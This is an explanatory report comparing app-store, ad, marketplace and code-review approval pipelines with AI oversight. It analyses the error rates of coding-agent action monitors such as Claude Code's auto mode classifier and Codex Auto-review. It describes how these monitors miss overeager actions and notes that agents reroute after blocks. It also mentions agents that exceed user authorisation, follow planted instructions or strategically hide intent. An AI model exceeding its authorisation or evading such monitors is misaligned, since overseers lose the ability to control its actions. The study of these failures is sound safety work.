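# What automated platform approval pipelines reveal about AI overseeing AI

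## What an approval pipeline is and how it resembles AI oversight

An approval pipeline is a series of checks on a submission before it goes live or runs, and sometimes afterwards. App stores use these pipelines for apps, advertising systems for ads, online marketplaces for product listings, and software teams for changes to shared code. The submitter is the person, company or AI system whose work is checked, and the reviewer is the person or machine that approves the work, blocks it or passes it on. Machines have long done part of the reviewing, and AI now produces a growing share of submissions, so one AI system often judges another's work. AI safety researchers have proposed supervising advanced AI systems in a broadly similar way. Unlike most of those proposals, platform pipelines have operated for years at very large scale.

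No established body of research compares approval pipelines with AI oversight. Most public facts about the pipelines come from the companies that run them, often in pages written to reassure customers. The parallels are this report's inferences, except where a named researcher draws them.

### One app, from upload to publication

To submit a new iPhone app, a developer uploads it to App Store Connect, Apple's website for developers, and adds a description, screenshots and contact details. If the app requires signing in, Apple also asks for a working demo account for the reviewer, according to its *App Review* page. The developer can then track the app's status through labels explained in Apple's *App and submission statuses*. "Waiting for Review" means that Apple has received the app but hasn't started reviewing it. "Invalid Binary" means that the app failed the technical requirements.

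An app goes through several checks before Apple approves or rejects it. Apple's *About App Store security* lists an automated scan for known malware, a human review of the description and screenshots for accuracy, and a manual check that the app does not request sensitive data unnecessarily. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), AI tools also compare the app with others and flag suspicious changes in updates, which helps human reviewers decide where to look most closely.

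If the reviewer rejects the app, the developer learns which guidelines it broke and can dispute the rejection, fix the app and resubmit it, or appeal to a review board. If the reviewer approves it, the label changes to "Pending Developer Release" or "Processing for Distribution", then to "Ready for Distribution". After that, users can still report problems, and Apple removes apps that turn out to break the rules. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something like a puzzle or a calculator before their developers altered them for financial fraud.

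### The general form and its variants

Without Apple's labels, the sequence is submission, an automatic filter, closer review, a decision and later checks. The filter runs on every submission and uses few resources. Closer review uses more, so most platforms reserve it for submissions the filter forwards. The platform then approves the submission, blocks it or sends it back for repair. Later checks look for mistakes among approved submissions.

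Platforms differ most in where human review fits into the pipeline. Apple promises in its *App Review Guidelines* that experts review every app. An Apple spokesperson also said that a human must review every submission, with AI tools increasingly assisting, according to a report by The Information relayed in 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*. On Google Play, the main store for Android phones, Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app, gives its human reviewers generative AI models to help find malicious patterns, and keeps rechecking apps after publication.

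People are less directly involved in reviewing ads. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes an AI that either removes an offending ad or, if the decision depends on context, flags it for trained operators. The operators' decisions become training data, so the AI learns to imitate the people whose work it takes over. An ad that the AI neither removes nor flags presumably runs without a person seeing it first, though this is an inference from Google's description.

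Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) explains that before sellers can list a product, the company collects government identity papers, bank statements and proof of address, and uses software to look for forgeries. AI then scans listings for trademark and copyright infringement before they go live. The same systems handle billions of attempted changes to product pages every day, far more than any staff could read. Amazon has told European customers that automated rules remove some non-compliant products and flag others for experts. Amazon keeps scanning after products are listed. Its *Robust Proactive Controls* mentions weekly scans of listings and customer interactions, and the company has begun using AI agents to search the store for products that earlier controls missed.

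Code repositories have an approval pipeline too. A programmer or a coding agent (an AI system that writes code and runs commands by itself) proposes a change, called a pull request, and the team merges it into the shared code if they approve. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a code-review model comments on every internal pull request at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests* recommends the tool to outside teams as an extra signal "before human merge approval", so a person still decides whether to merge.

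| Pipeline | Who submits | What reviews | What approval permits | Does a human still decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App stores (Apple, Google Play) | App developers | Automated scans, AI flags, human reviewers | Distribution to the store's users | At Apple, on every submission, by the company's account; at Google Play, a human team takes part |
| Ads (Google) | Advertisers | AI trained on human verdicts; operators for flagged ads | Showing the ad | Only on ads that the AI flags |
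| Marketplaces (Amazon) | Sellers | Identity checks, AI scans of listings, experts for flagged cases | Offering the product for sale | On some accounts and listings |
| Code merges (OpenAI's reviewer) | Programmers and coding agents | Automated tests, a code-review model, colleagues | Merging the change into shared code | Usually: the model comments and a person merges |

### When the submission is an action

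In the newest kind of pipeline, one AI approves another's actions as the other works. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces most of the user's permission prompts with a classifier that lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a workspace with limited access to files and the network. Its Auto-review feature sends any request to act outside the sandbox to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user.

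OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Anthropic later extended that default to most Claude apps, according to an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Auto mode follows the general form closely. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder. A fast yes-or-no filter, which leans towards blocking, checks everything else. Only flagged actions go on to a slower pass, in which the model reasons before it decides. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer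 route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode brings the human back in.

In Codex, the reviewer judges only requests to act outside the sandbox and never examines what the agent does inside it, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found another way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

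Checks after approval are weaker in AI oversight than in an app store. Apple can remove a bad app from its store, but nobody can take back a leaked password or, in many cases, restore a deleted database. Later checks can find such mistakes but not undo them, so more depends on the initial decision to approve.

### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can make a false approval, which lets through a submission that breaks the rules, or a false rejection, which blocks one that follows them. Suppose that 1,000 submissions arrive and 20 of them break the rules. The counts below are invented.

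| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 16 | 4 (false approvals) | 20 |
| Meets the rules | 49 (false rejections) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad submissions that the reviewer catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-approval rate is the share of bad submissions it approves, here 4 of 20, or 20%. The false-rejection rate is the share of acceptable submissions it blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked submissions that are bad, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

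That last figure looks wrong at first. This reviewer errs on only one acceptable submission in twenty, and yet three-quarters of its blocks are mistakes. The reason is that acceptable submissions outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group yields more blocks than a high catch rate on the small one. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false-rejection rate and $p$ the share of submissions that are bad, then

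$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

If the same reviewer sees 2 bad submissions in 1,000 instead of 20, precision drops to about 3%. This matters for coding agents, whose dangerous actions are rare. Trębacz and colleagues found too few dangerous cases in OpenAI's traffic to test safety on, so they built artificial ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The reviewer in the table is right 947 times out of 1,000. A reviewer that approved everything unread would be right 980 times, but its recall would be zero. Prevalence, the share of approved items that break the rules, can also mislead. It is only about 0.4% here (4 of 935), although the reviewer approved one in five bad submissions. Anthropic follows statisticians in calling the false-approval rate the false-negative rate and the false-rejection rate the false-positive rate.

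Platforms publish large numbers that resemble these quantities, but most measure something else. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions reviewed and 2,093,244 rejected, or 23%. The rejections correspond to the 65 blocks in the table, but Apple doesn't divide them into correct and mistaken ones. Apple also counts 387,087 submissions approved after rejection. This doesn't measure mistaken rejections, because many of those developers will simply have fixed something. Apple says that over 40% of unresolved issues concern completeness, which covers crashes, placeholder text and missing information. The 166,899 apps that Apple removed in 2025 don't measure false approvals either, because they include 72,271 from a cleanup of outdated apps and others that were harmless when the reviewer approved them.

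### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves, often with the help of other AI systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) traces the idea to Amodei and colleagues (2016) and Bowman and colleagues (2022). It describes the aim as enabling weaker but trustworthy supervisors to constrain stronger systems. These supervisors can be humans, smaller models or groups of imperfect evaluators.

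Their survey covers the main proposals for AI oversight. In training with AI feedback, a model judges outputs against written principles, replacing some human judgements. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that their arguments reveal what the judge would have missed alone. Task decomposition splits a hard evaluation into simpler parts that people can supervise, then recombines the results. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong model on a weaker model's judgements and tests whether the strong model still shows its abilities. A related line of work, AI control, designs safeguards meant to hold even when the supervised system is trying to defeat them.

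Trębacz explicitly connects code approval to AI oversight, presenting OpenAI's code reviewer as scalable oversight in practice and defining the goal as making people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Extending the connection to app stores, ads and marketplaces is an inference, and a weaker one, because a store reviewer checking a calculator app mostly has too much work to check, while the research proposals mainly address work that is too hard for the checker to understand. Code review involves both problems. Trębacz recalls dismissing one of the model's comments as wrong, then finding after an hour of digging that it was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade such comments also struggled when the code was not their own.

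Before applying the platform record to AI oversight, we therefore need to separate the failures caused by machine review itself from those caused by the platforms' business or their human opponents. An advertising company earns its money from the advertisers it reviews, which could bias its decisions. That bias need not recur when a laboratory supervises its own model, though a laboratory in a hurry to release has commercial pressures too. The people who turned approved calculator apps into fraud apps had money to gain and time to adapt.

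The coding-agent pipelines help separate these causes. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it overeagerly goes beyond what the user authorised, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions an attacker planted in something it read, or it pursues a goal of its own. Only the planted instructions involve a human opponent. A failure that appears both in an app store and with an overeager agent that nobody is attacking probably comes from machine review itself. A failure found only where fraud is profitable is weaker evidence of a problem with machine review. An agent with its own goals is harder to classify, because it would be a non-human opponent. When Anthropic described auto mode's design, it wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically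 hides its intent. The platforms' experience with human fraudsters may be more relevant to that case than their business setting suggests.

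## Review under load: queues, filters and shared verdicts

Overload can spoil review even when every submitter is honest and nobody profits from a bad decision. If a reviewer can examine 100 submissions an hour and 150 arrive, either the extra ones wait, the reviewer looks less closely, or the platform decides some of them without a close look. AI tools have made this problem worse by making it easier to produce things that need review. The App Store publicly had this problem in 2026.

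### The App Store in 2026

The most quoted figure comes from The Information, which used data from the research firm Sensor Tower to report that 235,800 new apps appeared in the App Store in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025. The likely cause was "vibe coding", in which a person describes an app in ordinary language and an AI writes the code. Some later accounts misreported the 84% figure. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* presented it as growth in submissions within a single quarter, but it is a year-on-year comparison and covers only apps that had already passed review. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* cites a rise of 60% from Appfigures, another firm that tracks app stores.

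New apps are also a small part of what Apple's reviewers handle, because every update is a submission too. The 235,800 apps come to about 18,000 a week, at a time when Apple was processing more than 200,000 submissions a week. The increase over the previous year was about 8,000 apps a week, or 4% of that load. The added work was probably greater than that, because a new app presumably takes longer to check than a minor update, the count leaves out rejected apps, and each new app later brings its own updates. Even so, total submissions are a better measure of load, and Apple has released several figures for them.

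| Period | Submissions, by Apple's account | Speed, by Apple's account |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.1 million in the year, or about 175,000 a week | |
| April 2026 | More than 200,000 a week | 90% within 48 hours; 1.5 days on average |
| June 2026 | "Well over 1,000" an hour, or at least 168,000 a week | |
| July 2026 | | 50% within 24 hours; over 90% within 48 hours |
| October 2026 | 378,000 a week | 1.5 days on average; 14 hours for minor updates |

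9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines* quoted the June figure from a speech by Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, at the company's developer conference. The July figures come from Apple's confirmation email, which a developer copied into a forum complaint, *App Stuck Waiting Review (routine update)* (2026). Apple gave the October figures to the trade site Mobilegamer.biz, which published them in *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). If Apple counted the same way throughout, the weekly load more than doubled between 2025 and the autumn of 2026.

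Apple denies that review became slower. A spokesperson told The Information so in April, citing the 48-hour figure in the table, as 9to5Mac relayed. But Apple was still promising developers on its App Review page that 90% of submissions take less than 24 hours. In *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), made to the UK competition regulator and also in effect from April, Apple undertook to "seek to" meet the 24-hour figure. In *Mac App Store Review Times Increasing*, the Mac developer Tsai (2026) noticed the gap between 24 and 48 hours and did not believe the denial. Tsai also pointed out that Mac apps are a small share of submissions, so their waits could triple without moving the overall average much.

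Developers report much longer waits than Apple's averages. In October several game studios, all anonymous, told Mobilegamer.biz that approvals which used to take one or two days were taking up to several weeks. One had five apps waiting for more than a week, though Google Play had approved all five within 24 hours. On Apple's developer forum, someone who had submitted an app on 7 October still had no decision more than 30 days later. But Gultsch (2026), who publishes a long-established Android app, wrote in September that Google Play's reviews now regularly took longer than a week.

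Both sides could be right, since an average can conceal a small share of very long waits. According to Apple's July email, half of submissions are decided within 24 hours and another 40% within 48. If those two groups average 12 and 36 hours, the slowest tenth must average 156 hours, or six and a half days, to bring the overall average to October's 1.5 days. At October's volume, that tenth is nearly 38,000 submissions a week, easily enough to fill a forum with complaints. The 12 and 36 hours are guesses, and Apple may not measure time the way developers experience it.

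Independent tracking supports Apple but doesn't settle the matter, because trackers tend to miss the longest waits. Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that tracked submissions in 2026 averaged between 6 and 15 hours of waiting and another hour or two in review. Runway's *App Store and TestFlight review times* covers only the release-software company's own customers and uses a truncated mean, which discards extreme values. In an older snapshot, its average wait for one September was about 11 hours, and the longest was almost 82 days. Complaints have the opposite bias, because developers whose apps go through in an hour rarely post about it.

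Better figures should come from Apple, which has promised the UK regulator that it will publish the share of reviews it completes within 24 hours and within four days, though only for UK-based developers. The 2026 figures are due by 31 March 2027. The regulator's first update on compliance should appear before the end of 2026, according to *Apple and Google commit to app store reforms*, a summary by the law firm Ashfords.

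### Why waits grow suddenly

Marco Arment, a developer whom Tsai quotes, reported in August that most reviews were taking six days or more. He doubted that AI-made apps were the cause, because the delays had appeared within about a month while AI coding had been growing all year. But queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how steady growth can produce a sudden delay.

The simplest model has one reviewer who handles submissions in order of arrival. Submissions arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and review times vary randomly around an average of $1/\mu$ hours, so that the reviewer's capacity is $\mu$ an hour. Let $W$ be the average time from submission to decision. If 80 submissions arrive each hour and each stays for a quarter of an hour, about 20 are in the system at any moment; in general the number is $\lambda W$. A new submission therefore finds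 $\lambda W$ others ahead of it on average. It has to wait while the reviewer deals with each of those, and then for its own review:

$$W = \frac{\lambda W + 1}{\mu}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

So the average time depends on spare capacity, the difference between what the reviewer can handle and what arrives. If the reviewer can handle 100 submissions an hour and 80 arrive, the spare capacity is 20 an hour and the average time is a twentieth of an hour, or 3 minutes. If 95 arrive, the average time is a fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes. Arrivals have risen by 19% and the time has quadrupled, although each review still takes 36 seconds. At 98 arrivals an hour, the average time is half an hour.

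If arrivals grow by 84% from the original 80 an hour, 147 submissions arrive each hour against a capacity of 100. The formula no longer applies, because the queue never settles and grows by 47 submissions every hour. After a day, more than 1,100 submissions are waiting and a new one would wait more than 11 hours. After a week, the wait is over three days and still rising. The 84% comes from the count of new apps and is not a measurement of Apple's total load, although the total did rise by up to 89% between April and October.

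App Review has many reviewers and probably several queues, so the minutes in this example don't apply to Apple. The steep rise in waits near full capacity does carry over, because it is common to queues with random arrivals. That weakens Arment's argument, since a store that had absorbed growth for months could slow down abruptly within weeks. The suspicion that something had broken inside Apple could still be right, because losing reviewers would also shrink spare capacity. Some waits don't look like queueing at all. One developer in Tsai's collection withdrew a Mac app after ten days without a decision, resubmitted it and had an answer in 20 minutes.

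The formula also implies that if Apple's average time stayed at 1.5 days while arrivals rose by as much as 178,000 a week, capacity must have risen by about as much. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it had expanded automation, and did not mention hiring. Yet in April it had said that a person must review every submission. If that still holds, Apple either has many more reviewers than it had in the spring or spends less human time on each submission. This is an inference from a toy model and two press statements, but if Apple is keeping the queue short by spending less human time per app, its averages would not show it.

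Apple also told Mobilegamer.biz that it now puts updates to existing apps ahead of new ones. This changes who waits but adds no review capacity. In the model with 95 arrivals an hour, suppose 75 are updates and 20 are new apps, and the reviewer always sets aside a new app when an update comes in. Updates then take 2.4 minutes on average and new apps 48, while the overall average stays at 12. The October reports fit this pattern. A studio with a five-year-old game told Mobilegamer.biz that its updates were no slower than before, and the bottleneck appeared to be new apps.

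Rejections make the queue longer too, because rejected work comes back. In November 2026 Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, told developers that reviews were taking up to 12 business days instead of the usual three to five days. It said much of the delay came from having to review games again, as VGC's *Steam says it’s ‘running behind’ when reviewing pre-release games* (2026) reported. If a share $q$ of submissions returns after each review, then $\lambda$ new submissions an hour become $\lambda/(1-q)$ reviews an hour. With 80 new submissions an hour and a fifth returning after each review, the reviewer faces 100 reviews an hour and has no spare capacity.

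A false rejection creates work for the platform as well as the submitter. Some studios complained to Mobilegamer.biz of rejections that seemed automated and were based on mistaken conclusions. Such automation saves reviewers time on the first pass, but they then lose some of it to resubmissions and appeals.

One remedy is to reduce the number of submissions. Valve now asks developers to run their game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it, because some had never done so. Apple tightened its rule against low-effort apps in June and has added safeguards against repeated submissions with the same unresolved problem. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, predicts that Apple will limit free submissions and charge for more, according to a November update to *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing* (Tsai, 2026). Fees would discourage careless submitters more than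 fraudsters, who can expect to earn the money back.

The other remedy is to spend less effort on most submissions and save it for the suspicious ones. Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, argues that Apple does too little of this, and that reviewing bug fixes to long-established apps takes reviewers' time away from catching scams. Platforms usually divide the effort with a filter, which introduces its own errors.

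### A fast filter before a slow reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode has the best-documented filter of this kind. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, stage 1 is a fast yes-or-no filter, and stage 2 is a slower pass that reasons about whatever stage 1 flags. Stage 2's decision on those actions is final, so auto mode blocks an action only when both stages flag it.

Stages 1 and 2 both receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Only the closing instruction differs, so stage 2 can reuse nearly all of stage 1's processing. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the results of its commands to the input, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions. Given only the commands, it missed the fewest overeager actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

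Anthropic measured false rejections on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured false approvals on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The bottom row of the table follows from the other two rows and does not come from Anthropic.

| | False rejections (10,000 real actions) | False approvals (52 overeager actions) | False approvals (1,000 artificial leaks) |
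|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Stage 2, on the actions that reach it | about 5% | about 11% | about 4% |

Two formulas connect the rows. Let $m_1$ be the share of bad actions that stage 1 lets through, and $m_2$ the share of the bad actions reaching stage 2 that stage 2 then clears. A bad action gets through if stage 1 misses it, or if stage 1 catches it and stage 2 releases it:

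$$\text{final misses} = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2.$$

Let $f_1$ be the share of acceptable actions that stage 1 flags, and $f_2$ the share of those that stage 2 goes on to block. An acceptable action stays blocked only if both stages make a mistake:

$$\text{final false rejections} = f_1 \times f_2.$$

Rearranging gives stage 2's own rates. For the overeager actions, $m_2 = (0.17 - 0.066)/(1 - 0.066)$, or about 11%. For the acceptable ones, $f_2 = 0.004/0.085$, or about 5%.

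Adding a second stage of this kind can therefore never reduce false approvals. Stage 2 never sees the bad actions that stage 1 approved, so it can't catch them, and any bad action it wrongly approves adds to the total. It does sharply reduce false rejections. A pipeline that blocked an action whenever either stage objected would instead have fewer false approvals and more false rejections. So a second check can make a pipeline stricter or more lenient, depending on how the verdicts combine.

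To see what Anthropic gains from the second stage, suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, a number invented for illustration. Stage 1 alone would catch about nine of them and block about 850 acceptable actions, so only about one block in a hundred would be correct. Both stages together would catch about eight and block 40 acceptable actions. Adding stage 2 therefore lets through one more dangerous action but spares the user or the agent about 800 needless blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra missed action does and how carefully a person would otherwise have checked.

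The filter also shortens the queue. If nearly all actions are acceptable, stage 1 sends only about one in twelve to stage 2, so the 147 submissions an hour that overwhelmed the reviewer in the earlier example would become about 13. Stage 1 still has to keep up with all 147, but a model that gives one-word answers can do that with far less compute than one that reasons, and a company can add copies of a model faster than it can train human reviewers.

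The false-approval figures are much less reliable than the false-rejection figures because they come from only 52 cases. The 17% rate represents about nine of those cases, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so another 52 cases collected in the same way could have given a noticeably different rate by chance. Stage 2's derived rate rests on only five or six cases and could plausibly lie anywhere between 5% and 23%. The same calculation for 0.4% of 10,000 gives a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 6.6% figure is odd because no whole number of cases out of 52 gives it. Perhaps Anthropic averaged several runs. The formula guarantees that the false-approval rate increases from stage 1 to the full pipeline, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

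The 52 cases may also not be typical. Anthropic adjusted stage 1 using this same test set, so its 6.6% may make it look better than it is. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. A classifier could well do worse on those.

Anthropic looked into why the classifier fails, and its findings may be more useful than the percentage. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. More careful reasoning in stage 2 doesn't obviously help. One possible reason is that it gives the classifier more opportunity to justify approving the action, which is speculation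 but is consistent with the higher miss rate after stage 2. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### One verdict for many ads

A filter still gives each submission its own verdict, but Google has gone further and applied one verdict to many submissions. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system the company deployed against sexual content in image ads. Reviewing every image ad with a large language model took too much computing power to be practical, at least at 2024 prices.

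The system first selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with recorded violations, or had received high scores from older, cheaper models. It then removed duplicates, inactive ads and anything already labeled, and chose a varied sample from the rest. The language model answered a yes-or-no question about each sampled image. Google's policy experts had written the question, and automatic tuning had improved the prompt. Finally, the system copied each verdict to the image's near-duplicates, including new ones as they arrived.

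Over 30 days, the system cut 400 million images to about 400,000 for the model to review. Copying the model's verdicts to other ads doubled the number marked as violations. The system had twice the recall of an earlier model that was not a language model, and better precision.

Qiao and colleagues do not give the level of recall, so doubling it could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. They report that the system helped remove more than 15% of the occasions when users would have seen an image ad that violated this policy. That is a real gain, though the figure doesn't show what happened to the rest. The formula for misses also applies here. If an image resembled no known violation, came from a clean account and scored low with the older models, the language model never received it, so the quality of its judgement made no difference.

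Copying verdicts adds a risk that the formula does not show. Suppose an advertiser uploads 1,000 near-identical images that break the rules, and the model misses 5% of such images. If it judged each one separately and its mistakes were independent, it would let through about 50. If it applied one verdict to all of them, it would let through none 95% of the time and all 1,000 the other 5%. The average is 50 in both cases. With 100 such groups, both methods would miss 5,000 of the 100,000 images on average. With separate verdicts, the total would rarely differ from that by more than 140, whereas with shared verdicts a total of 1,000 or 9,000 would be unsurprising. A shared verdict could also wrongly block 1,000 acceptable ads at once.

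This comparison is a little unfair to Google. A model that misjudges one image will probably misjudge a near-copy of it, so separate machine verdicts would not have been independent either. Sharing verdicts loses more when the alternative is a group of human reviewers, one of whom might have noticed what the others missed. The accuracy of shared verdicts also depends on the similarity measure. Two images can be nearly identical but differ in the one detail that breaks the rule, and then a correct approval of one is wrongly applied to the other.

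A wrong "acceptable" verdict could last longer than a wrong "violation". The system used images marked as violations to find similar suspects for the next round, so a wrong "violation" would send more images of the same kind to the model, which might judge some of them correctly. A wrong "acceptable" would not prompt this search, and because the system skipped images that the model had already reviewed, the mistake would stay in place until a user complaint or some other check exposed it. Qiao and colleagues do not discuss this difference; it is an inference from the steps they describe.

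Google has since published a method that uses old verdicts more loosely. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is shown relevant past examples, along with reasoning about them, when it judges a new ad. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up relevant material and adding it to the model's prompt.) The method is designed for speed and lets Google start enforcing against a new kind of violation within days. The abstract reports better generalisation than earlier models but gives no error rates. Because the model weighs old verdicts as evidence, one mistake no longer automatically decides a thousand cases, but a bad example could still mislead the model whenever the system retrieves it.

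Coding agents have shared verdicts too. A Claude Code user can write a rule that always allows a certain kind of command, so one approval covers every later command that fits. When auto mode starts, it keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, and drops those known to let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic says that the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier, and admits that its list of rules to drop will never be complete. The classifier can also apply an earlier approval too broadly when no rule exists. In some of the misses that Anthropic examined, it allowed a dangerous action because the user had approved a similar one earlier in the session.

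## Decision thresholds: how certain a reviewer must be before it blocks

Many automated reviewers give each submission a score, such as an estimated probability that it breaks the rules. The platform blocks any submission that scores above a threshold it has chosen. Two platforms with the same detector can make very different mistakes if one blocks at 50% and the other at 95%.

### Deriving the threshold

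Suppose a submission has probability $p$ of breaking the rules. Let $C_{\text{approve}}$ be the cost of a false approval and $C_{\text{reject}}$ the cost of a false rejection. Approving is a mistake only if the submission is bad, so its expected cost is $p \times C_{\text{approve}}$. Blocking is a mistake only if the submission is acceptable, so its expected cost is $(1-p) \times C_{\text{reject}}$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

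$$p \times C_{\text{approve}} > (1-p) \times C_{\text{reject}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p > \frac{C_{\text{reject}}}{C_{\text{reject}} + C_{\text{approve}}}.$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold. If both errors are equally bad, it is 50%. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a false alarm that is four times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 4/(4+1), or 80%.

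The calculation also works backwards. A threshold $t$ implies that a false rejection is $t/(1-t)$ times as bad as a false approval, so a platform that bans advertisers only at 95% certainty acts as if a wrongful ban were 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. If 20 advertisers each score exactly 95%, about 19 are fraudsters and one is honest. The platform would have no preference between banning all 20, which wrongs one honest business, and banning none, which leaves 19 fraudsters in place.

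*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule and shows how costs can differ from one submission to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment of $x$ dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $x$, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of $x$. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment is therefore $20 + x$ dollars worse for the bank than refusing it, and refusing a legitimate payment is $20 + 0.02x$ dollars worse than approving it. The bank should refuse a $20 payment if fraud is more than 34% likely and a $1,000 payment if it is more than about 4% likely. It will refuse many large payments that are probably legitimate, which Elkan considers rational.

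The rule assumes that each mistake leaves the decider worse off than the correct decision would have. If a false approval leaves the decider better off than a refusal, Elkan's analysis implies that the best policy for the decider is to approve everything, whatever the scores. An advertising platform might be in that position because fraudsters pay for their ads too, but a bank that must cover fraud losses is not.

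### When a score of 95% does not mean 95%

The derivation assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues call a classifier calibrated if, for example, 70% of the emails it scores as 70% likely to be spam are spam. In rain forecasts published in 1920, which they use as an illustration, it rained on eight of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast chance was between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. A single case can't reveal such an error, so a platform that wants to check its 95% scores has to investigate many advertisers with scores near 95% and count the fraudsters.

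Many machine-learning methods produce overconfident scores unless developers correct them. If only 80% of the advertisers scored at 95% are fraudsters, the platform's real threshold is 80% and the implied cost ratio is 4 instead of 19.

A change in the share of bad submissions can distort the scores much more. Suppose a company trains a classifier on examples of which half are fraudulent, and the classifier gives a new advertiser a score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If only 1% of real advertisers are fraudsters, Elkan's correction divides those odds by 99, giving 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%. Instead of correcting the scores, the company can try many thresholds on past cases with known answers and keep the one whose errors do the least harm, a method that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. This works even if the scores are poor probabilities,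 as long as they rank submissions well. But it needs reliable answers for the past cases, and a fraud team may never learn whether many of the advertisers it approved were fraudulent.

### Meta's rule for advertisers

According to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that they were committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising, but "penalty bids" made them pay more to win auctions for ad space. Meta therefore sold fewer scam ads but earned more from those it did sell. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

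The 19-to-1 ratio assumes a choice between banning an advertiser and doing nothing, but penalty bids are a third option. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a penalty prevents half the harm a fraudster would do and harms an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban. Replacing the penalty with a ban then prevents only the remaining half of the fraudster's harm, while adding nine-tenths of a ban's full harm to an honest advertiser. With these numbers, a 95% threshold implies that a wrongful ban is about 11 times as bad as a missed fraudster. That still heavily favours suspected advertisers, but less than a 19-to-1 ratio does. The November article also doesn't say whether Meta's scores were calibrated.

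The same documents projected that 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. A narrower internal estimate put annual revenue from ads with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying that it counted many legitimate ads and that the company had later arrived at a lower figure. Stone declined to provide that figure and said the documents as a whole gave a selective view. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The fall in reports is some evidence of improvement, although it also depends on how readily people report.

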